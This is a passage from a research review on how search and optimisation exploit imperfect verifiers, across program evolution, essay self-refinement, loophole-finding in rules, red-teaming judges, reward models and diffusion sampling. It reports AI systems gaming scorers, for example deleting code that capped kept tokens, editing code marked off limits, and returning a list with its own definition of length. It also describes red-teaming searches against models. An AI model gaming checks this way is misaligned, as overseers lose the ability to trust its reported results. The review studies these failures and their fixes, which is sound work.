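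Their work on the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can move around a corner, shows how to avoid this. They also tried a three-dimensional version. They moved the shape in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way. A scorer like this has no blind spots because it can only underrate a candidate, but its scores are slightly low. It guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81 for their best solid, and they estimate that the real volume is 1.84.

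Other scorers omit a requirement. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), a search on a Heilbronn problem placed points outside the triangle and received 0.02708 from a weak scorer, although the true score was zero. A later phase of the search produced a valid placement. The scorer that Oved and colleagues used for the same type of problem rejects any point outside the triangle, and none of their 120 runs ended on an exploit.

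When a verifier omits a check, a tiny edit can produce the highest-scoring program. The cache exploits in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* came from deleting a few characters that limited how many tokens the program kept. When those characters were restored, the two programs' scores fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0.

A longer OpenEvolve run in the same study lost a good program this way. In round 1,073, its best program was genuine and scored 90.7, within about half a point of the best policy the researchers had found. By round 1,264, an exploit that scored 95.6 had replaced it. The model had made the same deletion in a part of the code that the starting program marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve didn't mention the marks in its prompt or enforce them. The researchers now count the tokens at every stage of scoring and treat a wrong count as invalid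 output. They also propose that OpenEvolve reject edits outside the permitted region.

The search didn't need feedback to find that exploit. The exploit takes one small edit, with no intermediate score gains to guide the search, so independent edits to the starting program might have found it just as quickly. Evolution helped by making many edits and keeping the one that scored highest.

Programs can also change what the scorer measures. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The system could not edit the scoring code, but one evolved program returned a new type of list with its own definition of length, so a scorer that checked the list's length would get whatever value the program specified.

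The mathematicians usually dealt with exploits by watching a short run, changing the scorer and starting again. Before each run, a second model checked the set-up for known weaknesses. Bäuerle and colleagues say this caught many common problems, but exploits were still frequent during the runs. They give no counts, so it is unclear how much the check helped.

A scorer can also record a failure as a success. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write prompts to test a model's defences against misuse. Some of the evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scorer counted the missing replies as successful attacks. Counting missing replies as failures reduced the problem.

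The same team used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Much of an early improvement in the score seems to have come from lucky random starts, and the final designs gained less on separate test data than their search scores had indicated. Scoring each design from several random starts reduced this noise.

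### Removing exploits from the parent pool

If exploits spread by becoming parents, a search can try to keep them out of the parent pool. Ishibashi and colleagues built a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads each new program after scoring and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

They tested it on packing 26 circles into a square of side 1, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii. Each version had two runs of 40 million tokens. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no detector, the highest raw scores were above ten billion. The table gives the best scores after removing any above 3. In half the versions, the agents could also look up the results of past attempts in a database.

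| Model | Past results available | Best score with detector | Best score without detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The detector kept absurd scores out of the results, but it never led to a better valid packing. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the search with the stronger model, but their scores do not support this. The detector's checks also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

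This is still a poor test of whether takeover does harm. The best human packing scores 2.634, so the runs without a detector already had almost nothing left to gain. They may have found their good packings before the exploits spread, or on islands the exploits had not reached. A task with more room for improvement would be more informative.

The detector flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs when past results were unavailable and 16.6% when they were available. Access to past results may have made exploits more common, but two runs per version are too few to be confident. The detector is also a verifier that can miss exploits or reject legitimate programs, and nobody checked its verdicts against an independent standard.

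None of the weaker model's programs were flagged, and Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that stronger models exploit scorers more. *SpecBench*, however, found larger gaps with weaker models. The two results are compatible because a weak model can fail hidden tests just by writing poor code, while inflating a packing score to ten billion takes some skill.

Access to the scorer may matter as much as evolution does. Vesper's agents could read files and run code, and the scoring code was in the same repository. OpenEvolve used GPT-5.2-Codex on the same task with the same token budget, but asked the model for only one reply at a time. It produced about 1,500 programs, three times as many as Vesper produced without a database or detector, and none scored above 3.

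The earlier study in *SpecBench* asked the model to review its own search for signs of exploitation and added any warning to later prompts. On the GPU tasks, 78.5% of searches without reviews improved the visible score but not the real one. Reviews after a random 15% of steps reduced this to 61.5%, and reviews after each new best score reduced it to 59.1%. But reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not help, which suggests that chance explains part of the difference. On ten algorithm-design problems, reviews after each new best score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

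For circle packing, rejecting any solution whose radii sum to more than 3 would have removed the worst exploits without using any tokens. This limit never rejects a valid packing, because the circles' areas cannot add up to more than the area of the square, so the sum of 26 radii cannot exceed $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88. It would still accept slightly overlapping circles whose radii sum to 2.7, so a complete repair has to check every pair of circles for overlap.

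## What happens when text is revised to raise a learned score?

An essay or a chat reply can't be tested by running it, as a program can, so the verifier is usually a second language model or a classifier trained on human labels. A rewrite can raise the verifier's score without improving the text. Two studies from 2024 found this happening within a conversation, with no change to the model's weights. Researchers call it *in-context reward hacking*.

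### Essays that one model writes and grades

In one of the two studies, by Alexander Pan and others, a language model repeatedly rewrote tweets to win more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, and so did toxicity, which the score didn't measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a stricter case by having a model and human readers grade the same text by the same rubric.

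The experiment started with 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, then rewrote it in a second role as its author. After five rounds, 23 people with a background in the humanities graded all the versions. Three people graded each version, and nobody graded two versions of the same essay.

The model's grades started close to the human grades, then rose well above them and stayed high in the last round, when the human grades fell. Both sets of grades kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human grades for depth, detail and style levelled off or declined. GPT-4 also graded its own essays too generously, though the human grades for its later drafts rose.

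Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge misread the rubric in the same way, so the essays drift towards ones that fool both. Another of their results counts against this explanation. When GPT-3.5 graded the same essays without the earlier drafts and comments in its prompt, its grades stayed close to the human ones. An essay that exploited a blind spot in the model itself should have fooled it with or without that context.

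The grade was probably too high because the judge graded the revised essay in the same conversation where it had requested changes. When a judge's prompt contains the judge's earlier request for more vivid detail, followed by an essay that supplies it, the judge may raise the grade regardless of how well the essay reads. If so, grading the final essay in a new conversation would remove most of the error.

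The results also depended on whether the two roles saw the same number of earlier rounds. Each role's prompt included either one or three. When the numbers matched, the model's grades diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history alone can't explain this, since mismatched roles have more history in total than two roles with one round each. But there were only 23 series of essays per setting, and it isn't clear why a mismatch should help.

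The study doesn't show that feedback exploits a judge faster than sampling does. It didn't compare feedback with independent rewrites, and each new draft replaced the last regardless of its grade.

### Later replications

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar exploit in a system that revises prompts. A judge scored a model's explanations of its decisions and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the model's prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock preamble full of those words. The preamble added no meaning, but it raised the score of every later output because it was part of the prompt.

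This judge was already less reliable than it seemed. It matched human labels 80% of the time on the small subset of the data that its developers had used to adjust its instructions, but 51.9% of the time on the full set.

Quality can also fall during revision without exploitation. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers and gradually became less accurate, while a majority vote over independent samples kept improving. The paper attributes the decline to mistakes in earlier drafts, which make the model more likely to repeat them. Some of the decline in the human essay grades may have the same cause, so a falling human grade is evidence of exploitation only if the judge's grade stays level or rises.

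A judge that starts from a blank prompt isn't always safe either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to write maths answers that the model itself would accept when judging them. In one run, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. Acceptance rose in three of five runs and fell slightly in the other two.

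In the same run, the share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-4B, a different model that had no part in the training, rose from 35% to 62%. In this case the exploit was in the text itself and did not depend on a shared conversation. When the training signal instead came from a judge that solved each problem before checking the answer, the judge accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers. This works for maths but not for essays, which have no answer for the judge to work out beforehand.

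### Looking for loopholes in rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of search on the same tasks. They built 72 simulated rule systems, in which a plan earns points for outcomes such as money saved. The rules act as the verifier, and a loophole is a blind spot in them. Thirty-two of the systems reconstruct real regulations as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds.

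A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the plans, and a Gemini model simulated and scored the results. The prompt asked for a high score and did not mention loopholes. Liu and colleagues then counted how many of the withheld amendments described a loophole that at least one plan had used.

Each method generated 60 plans per rule system. Best-of-N generated them independently. When iterative prompting found a loophole, it added a ban on that loophole to later prompts. Evolutionary prompting combined and altered high-scoring plans. Reinforcement learning used the growing list of bans and also updated the model's weights. The table gives the average share of loopholes found, and its last column weights all 72 rule systems equally.

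| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Planted, invented worlds | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 46.1% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% | 56.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning beats the other searches at the same budget, but it did so only on the real rules. Best-of-N did best in the invented worlds, and the top three methods were about three points apart across all 72 systems. Retelling the planted loopholes in an invented world raised best-of-N's result by 16 points, more than twice the margin by which it trailed reinforcement learning on the real rules.

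Iterative prompting is the closest of these methods to the essay experiment, and it found fewer loopholes than independent sampling on two of the three sets. Liu and colleagues say that both methods stay close to what the original model would write. That may explain why feedback in the prompt didn't help, but not why iterative prompting did worse than independent sampling.

The methods had the same budget of plans but used different amounts of computation. Prompts get longer as the list of bans grows, and reinforcement learning also has to update the weights. Another weakness is that the measure lets one plan count for many loopholes, so a method could do well by learning to crowd more tricks into each plan. For example, one plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of ten amendments.

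Liu and colleagues also asked the model directly to find and use a loophole, but only to see how often it refused. It refused often, though it almost never refused when asked to score well on the same task. They did not count the loopholes the model found when asked directly, so those can't be compared with the rest.

Human reviewers agreed with the automatic matching of plans to amendments in 93 of 100 cases. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning also exploited the simulator. Given two plans, the model correctly guessed which one the simulator would score higher 53.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against exploitation, but training can reinforce a pattern that a model cannot identify when asked.

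*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing weights, selecting among outputs and revising prompts in theory, and also finds that no method is always the most vulnerable. In a small worked example, moving the scoring error to a different output changes what each method favours. How far each method moves from its starting point is therefore not enough to rank the methods by vulnerability.

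### False successes in red-teaming

Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The search generates prompts, a target model replies, and a classifier or language-model judge labels each reply harmful or harmless. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts labeled harmful. Here, an exploit is a harmless reply that the classifier or judge labels harmful. Exploits count as successes, so a search guided by the scores will look for more of them.

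*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request. The paper estimates that scorers based on simple text patterns flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. As with unit tests on hard problems, most positives are false when real successes are rare. If 5% of attempts really succeed, such a scorer reports a success rate of 33%, and only 14% of the replies it flags are harmful. Repeated attempts make a false success more likely, with a 97% chance of at least one in ten harmless replies if the errors are independent.

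*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 6,642 human labels, all for replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful. In one comparison, parallel sampling had the highest reported success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after correcting for false positives. It makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to err. A search can therefore heavily exploit a scorer's errors without using feedback.

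It is unclear how often the first judge was right, because the paper counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what those counts imply.

Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies. They would do better in ordinary use, because the first judge had already removed the easy harmless cases from this sample. On replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a judge called JailJudge ranked a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 64% of the time for an attack that did not use judge scores, but only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, for a version of that attack guided by a judge. This is consistent with feedback finding replies that confuse judges, but the result comes from a single judge and a single target model.

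However, the attacks did not follow the usual pattern of overoptimization. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently.

A scorer can produce roughly the right success rate even when most of the replies it flags are harmless. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common scorers on the same 1,040 replies, 48 of which a human annotator had marked as harmful. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 replies, but only 13 of them were among the annotator's 48. Many of the others were refusals of requests about weapons.

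The choice of scorer can also decide which model looks safer. Wan and colleagues found that the two target models scored almost the same on the annotator's labels, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The two classifiers ranked them in opposite orders, with one giving 4.4% and 1.9% and the moderation classifier giving 3.5% and 7.7%. The labels came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. Still, only 13 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used human annotation.

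*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that false positives depend on the kind of attack. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may cause confused replies, which some judges mistake for harmful ones. Such an attack could seem stronger than another because judges count more of its failures as successes.

Scorer errors can also make a success rate too low. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a panel of three automated evaluators agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 attempts. The panel missed 23.6% of real successes, but its false-positive rate was below 3% in every area except chemical threats, where it was 7.6%.

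### Why searches repeat themselves

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains why a red-teaming search tends to settle on a few prompts. Reinforcement learning makes the search model more likely to write whatever has scored well, and nothing rewards it for trying something else. If those prompts exploit the scorer, the reported success rate can be high even though almost none of the successes are real.

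They add a reward for novelty, which is higher the more a new prompt differs from all earlier ones in word sequences and meaning. This produced much more varied prompts, with at least as many successes as judged by the classifier. The search found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labeled toxic from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had produced no toxic replies to a standard set of prompts.

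The paper's main results include four of these replies, none of them toxic in any ordinary sense. The classifier gave a 94% probability of being toxic to a reply that tells the user a medical career is unrealistic because the user is a language model, and 51% to one that denies college football is a real activity. All four thank the user and then dispute the question. The novelty reward made the prompts differ, but these replies follow one template, so the search may have found many different prompts that lead to the same blind spot. Four examples are too few to show how common this was among the 196.

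A separate classifier can detect such errors if it doesn't share them. *DiveR-CT* (2024) scored all the prompts from several searches with both the classifier that had guided the searches and a separate one. A search that only maximized the guiding classifier's score had a much lower success rate on the separate classifier. The paper's method, which also optimizes for diversity, reduced this overoptimization.

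*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) reserves space for different kinds of prompt instead of rewarding novelty. Its archive is a grid of ten types of risk and ten styles of attack, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. A new prompt replaces the old one in its cell only if a judge finds that it led to a less safe reply. The judge compares the two replies instead of scoring them, partly because a search that reaches the top of a fixed scale has nothing left to improve.

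One trick can still fill the grid if small variations of it suit every cell. A filter therefore rejects the new prompts that are too similar to their parents, about 24% of all new prompts. With the filter, the reported success rate fell from 99% to 92%, and a measure of overlap between prompts fell from 0.79 to 0.42.

Human checks gave mixed results. On 100 replies from the general safety tests, two people agreed with each other 83% of the time and with the two automatic scorers nearly as often, at 81% and 78%. On cybersecurity prompts, the automatic scorer reported 100% success against all four target models, while human experts put it at 94%, 92%, 80% and 80%. At most a fifth of the reported successes against any model were therefore false, so a diverse search can find many real failures even with a scorer that overcounts them.

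### Retraining a reward model on its errors

A developer can also search for exploits on purpose and use them to repair the verifier. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. With R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the other, the search maximizes

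$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad\text{while keeping}\quad R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

where T(x) is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt.

Suppose λ is 10. A response that scores 3 on the target and 1 on the second model gets a reward of −7. One that scores 1 and −2 gets 21, despite its lower target score. The search therefore ranks a response that one model clearly overrates above one that both models rate well. Without the threshold, none of the attacks in the paper's controlled test succeeded, because the search can raise its reward by writing responses that both models score poorly.

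Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. Human annotators compared each adversarial response with an ordinary one that the targeted model had scored lower. The attack succeeded if the annotators judged the adversarial response worse.

| Target reward model | Search for disagreement | Search for high scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
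| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

The right-hand column shows ordinary overoptimization, in which a generator trains for three times the optimal duration. In the controlled test, this generator often produced good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Searching only for a higher score can therefore be a slow way to find serious exploits, even with plenty of feedback.

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest Nemotron to responses without punctuation. Exploits found for one model barely worked on the others, whereas the persuasive maths answers worked on both Gemma and Qwen.

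Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each labeling an ordinary response as better than an exploit. They then train a new model from scratch and attack it again. Generators trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before quality fell. The score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so the test barely measures this kind of robustness.

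The method needs about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Using more than about 1,000 exploits made the results worse, probably because the exploits are too alike. The search also can't find errors that the two reward models share, since it looks for disagreement between them.

### Do repaired blind spots stay closed?

The attack by Bukharin and colleagues stopped working after two rounds of repair. They reran the whole search after each round, which is a much harder test than retrying the old exploits. But they used the same kind of search each time, and a different kind might still succeed.

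Samvelyan and colleagues found that a model can resist nearly all prompts from earlier searches and still be vulnerable to a new one. They trained a Llama 2 model to refuse prompts from 12 archives, then tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The attack success rate fell from more than 90% to below 1%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts it found succeeded. They repaired the target model rather than the scorer, but the same gap could appear with a reward model if developers tested it only on exploits from an earlier search.

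Liu and colleagues continued their search for 100 rounds on five sets of real rules, adding a ban for each new loophole. The searches kept finding more, ending with between 12 and 65 per set. Many later plans reused an old mechanism in new wording, because the bans described what a trick looked like and not why it worked. The bans had some effect. In four of the five sets, no plan in the last round satisfied all of them, although a round contained only six plans.

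A scorer can also change while the search is running. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), one model wrote problems, another solved them, and a learned reward model scored the results. When the reward model stayed fixed, the system learned to exploit it. Retraining the reward model along the way greatly reduced this exploitation, whether the new training data were real or generated by the system.

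A few correct answers may be enough to prevent a collapse in accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on an evaluator's yes-or-no judgements of its solutions. Accuracy improved at first and later dropped sharply, while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator judged "yes". When the evaluator had the correct answer for 1% of the prompts, training stayed stable.

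## Which search methods exploit a verifier more slowly?

A developer who can't repair a verifier can still change how a search uses its scores. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that independent sampling, which uses no feedback, quickly overfitted the verifier in experiments with image generators. Small steps guided by feedback reduced the overfitting.

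### Searching for better noise

Diffusion models turn random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. If nothing else is random, the starting noise determines the image, so a method can search for better images by searching for better starting noise.

Ma and colleagues compared three methods. Random search is best-of-N applied to the starting noise. Zero-order search starts from one random noise sample, tries a few others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best of them and repeats. Search over paths works on half-finished images. It adds different noise to several copies of each, denoises them a little further than before, keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats until the images are finished.

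In their first test, Ma and colleagues had the generator make images of ImageNet classes and used a classifier's score for the intended class as the verifier. They judged sets of 50,000 images by two standard measures. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier recognizes each image confidently and the set covers many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the average and spread of image features in the generated set with those of real images. A lower FID is better, and too little variety raises it.

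Under random search, the Inception Score kept improving, but FID eventually got worse. Individual images looked increasingly realistic, while the set covered less of the variety in real photographs. Both local methods reduced this problem while still raising the Inception Score. According to Ma and colleagues, random search converges quickly on whatever the verifier scores highly because it searches the whole space of noises, while the local methods stay close to where they started.

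This failure differs from the exploits in earlier sections because each image's score may be accurate. The verifier scores one image at a time, so its scores can't reflect that a thousand pictures of dogs all show the same pose. The repetition wouldn't matter to someone who wanted a single picture of a dog.

### Locality or weaker optimization?

Small steps might preserve variety because they stay near a random starting point, or because they raise the score less. Ma and colleagues tried zero-order search with three step sizes. The largest step reached the highest Inception Score, and its FID began to rise after about 1,000 passes through the network. It also lost the most variety, but this result fits both explanations because the largest step both raised the score most and searched farthest from the starting point.

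A second experiment allows a comparison at equal score. The generator, FLUX.1-dev, generated one image for each of 200 text prompts. Every method had 2,880 network passes for its search, enough for 96 images. One of three verifiers guided each search: a predictor of aesthetic ratings; CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt; or ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then graded the chosen images out of 100. The table gives gains over images made without search.

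| Guiding verifier | Method | Gain in verifier's score | Gain in grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | Random | 0.59 | 1.75 |
| Aesthetic | Zero-order | 0.54 | 1.61 |
| Aesthetic | Paths | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| CLIPScore | Random | 0.11 | 1.86 |
| CLIPScore | Zero-order | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| CLIPScore | Paths | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | Random | 0.61 | 2.80 |
| ImageReward | Zero-order | 0.53 | 1.93 |
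| ImageReward | Paths | 0.52 | 2.04 |

At equal compute, random search always gained the most on both measures. It also gained at least as many grade points per point of verifier score as the other two methods. With the aesthetic verifier, all three gained about 3.0. With ImageReward, random search gained 4.6, search over paths 3.9 and zero-order search 3.6.

Searching for a high CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score by 0.11 under random search and by 0.07 or 0.08 under the two local methods. This difference favours the local methods, since it is slightly larger than the gains in CLIPScore would explain, but 200 prompts and one automatic grader can't establish a difference that small. The searches may also have tried too few candidates to cause serious overoptimization. When Ma and colleagues guided random search with a combination of the three verifiers, the grade was still rising between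 16 and 64 candidates.

Zero-order search can optimize more aggressively than random search even when its steps are small. Suppose the score rises steadily in one direction of the noise space, and each new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the one it came from. After 60 rounds with two candidates each, zero-order search would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average score, while the best of 120 independent noises would be about 2.6 above it. Random search won in practice, so either the score varies too irregularly for small steps to follow it or the steps were too small.

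Staying local also doesn't keep a search among realistic outputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, point out that local search can get stuck at a local maximum, and that simple gradient steps on a half-finished image can produce adversarial images, which score well without looking right. They repeatedly add and remove noise between gradient steps, which pulls the image back towards what the generator normally makes. Zero-order search avoids the problem because each candidate begins as ordinary noise, which the generator then turns into an image.

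### Tests on sound and infrared images

Jin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution*, repeated the comparison on recordings that had lost their high frequencies, which the generator fills in. Each search had 120 candidates. The verifiers measured qualities such as how well a voice matched the speaker's other recordings. None of them used the original recording, so the distance between its spectrum and that of the restored recording is an independent check.

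Random search raised the guiding verifier's score more than zero-order search did in all 14 comparisons, but results were more mixed on the independent check, which measured closeness to the original recording. For recordings cut off at 4 kHz, each method came closer in five of ten comparisons. For those cut off at 8 kHz, zero-order search came closer in seven, random search in one, and they tied in two.

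The strongest evidence for small steps comes from a set of sound effects cut off at 8 kHz, where the verifier scored how well a sound matched a text description. Random search raised that score by 0.101 and zero-order search by 0.050. But random search slightly increased the distance from the original sound, from 2.49 to 2.53, while zero-order search reduced it to 2.43.

Even this does not show that locality was the cause. Random search with few enough candidates would also have gained only 0.050, and its distance might then have been just as low. A fair test would stop both methods at the same score. Zero-order search was also less local than its description suggests, since its candidates varied about 85% as much as random search's.

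In infrared imaging, random search beat zero-order search on both verifier score and FID. Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, gave each method 336 network passes, or 12 images. Random search raised the verifier's score from 0.12 to 0.60 and lowered FID from 74.6 to 66.7. Zero-order search reached a score of 0.42 and an FID of 69.2. FID fell by about 16 per point of score with random search and about 18 with zero-order search. The two methods therefore look much the same at equal scores, and random search raised the score more on the same budget.

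### Resampling instead of ranking

The image and audio results concern how far a search moves between candidates, but changing how strictly a search selects can also restrain it. Beam search always keeps the top-ranked partial solutions, while particle filtering, a method from statistics, randomly samples which ones to keep.

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, adapted it to maths problems. The search keeps N partial solutions, known as particles. In each round, the generator adds a step to every particle, and a process reward model scores the results. The search converts the scores to weights $w_i$ and draws N new particles from the old ones, with replacement. The chance that a draw picks particle i is

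$$\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}.$$

Suppose four particles have weights of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their chances in each draw are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so four draws produce an average of 2.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 copies of them, respectively. If only the third is on a correct path, that path has a 31% chance of surviving the round. A beam search that kept the top two particles would always drop it.

With more particles, the finished solutions approach a fixed distribution instead of moving further towards the top scores. In the idealized version, a solution's share is proportional to the generator's probability of writing it, multiplied by the scores of all its steps. If every step scores 1.0 in a ten-step exploit and 0.9 in a ten-step correct solution, the scores raise the exploit's share relative to the correct solution's by a factor of only $(1/0.9)^{10}$, or about 2.9, however many particles there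 are. The verifier's errors still multiply across steps, but an exploit that the generator rarely writes stays fairly rare among the finished solutions.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with a budget of 64 solutions. The middle column shows results for DVTS, a method that runs several separate beam searches side by side.

| Generator | Best-of-N | Parallel beam searches | Particle filtering |
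|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Puri and colleagues report that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times better than its closest competitor. With 8 particles, it matched the accuracy that DVTS reached with 32 solutions on the smaller Llama model and 128 on the larger. They left out ordinary beam search because earlier work found it weaker than DVTS at budgets above 16.

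These are large gains for a method that uses feedback at every step, and they fit the earlier finding by Yu, Li and Wang that choosing survivors almost at random preserved more correct paths. But Puri and colleagues compared accuracy at equal compute, not at equal verifier scores, so particle filtering may have avoided more of the verifier's errors, or it may have found more solutions that deserved high scores.

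### Overconfident early scores

Particle filtering still narrows its search too early when the first few scores differ by more than they should. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model to score 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 problems and estimated each one's actual chance of reaching a correct answer. The model's scores were consistently too high. Early steps are weak evidence of the final answer, so their scores should be cautious and close together.

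In the example, doubling the weights to 4, 2, 0 and −2 cuts the third particle's chance of survival from 31% to 6%. After a few such rounds, all the particles descend from the same early step, much as in a beam search.

A standard measure of this collapse is the effective sample size. If $p_i$ is the chance of picking particle i in one draw, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

It equals N when all the particles have equal chances and 1 when one particle has all the probability. The original weights give 2.1 out of 4, and the doubled ones give 1.3.

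Giannone and colleagues propose *entropic particle filtering*, which evens out the resampling odds during the first half of the solution whenever the effective sample size (ESS) is half of N or less. It divides the weights by a temperature that starts at N/ESS and shrinks as the solution gets longer. At the start, the doubled weights would give a temperature of about 3.0, which would raise the third particle's chance of survival from 6% to 45%. The method can also look one step ahead and favour particles whose next step also scores well.

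The results on AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, were uneven. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over budgets of 2 to 32 particles rose from 19.8% to 25.1% on the 2025 problems but fell from 21.6% to 21.0% on the 2024 problems.

The fix helped more when solutions could be long. With up to 12,000 tokens per solution, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 28.8% of the 2025 problems with best-of-N, 26.6% with ordinary particle filtering and 38.9% with the entropic version. Feedback at every step was slightly worse than no step-by-step feedback until the search gave less weight to early scores. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the fix made almost no difference.

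In runs on AIME, the average step score was lower than under ordinary particle filtering for the first 50 to 60 steps, then higher, so less optimization overall does not explain the gain. By optimizing less early on, the search found solutions that the verifier also scored higher in the end. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce the harm from overconfidence but cannot correct a verifier that is consistently wrong.

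### Selecting less strictly at the end

The same idea works for finished outputs. Softened best-of-N draws N candidates and returns one at random, with candidate i having probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is its score and β sets how strict the choice is. At β = 0 this is a random pick, and for very large β it becomes ordinary best-of-N.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound how far this moves the output distribution. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence is at most

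$$\ln\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\beta}}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm replaces the factor N for ordinary best-of-N. A candidate is most favoured when it scores 1 and the other N − 1 score 0. It is then selected with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+N-1)$, and multiplying by N gives the fraction. As N grows, the fraction approaches $e^\beta$. With β = 3, neither an exploit nor a rare correct answer can become more than about 20 times as likely, even with a million samples.

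Aminian and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, with a language model judging the results. With a weak reward model, Beaver, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline. With a stronger reward model, best-of-N didn't get worse at large N. Wachi and colleagues found a similar difference between Beaver and Skywork. In Aminian and colleagues' tests, the choice of reward model mattered far more than the selection rule. Average harmlessness stayed between 0.47 and 0.53 with the weak model and rose above 0.8 with the strong one.

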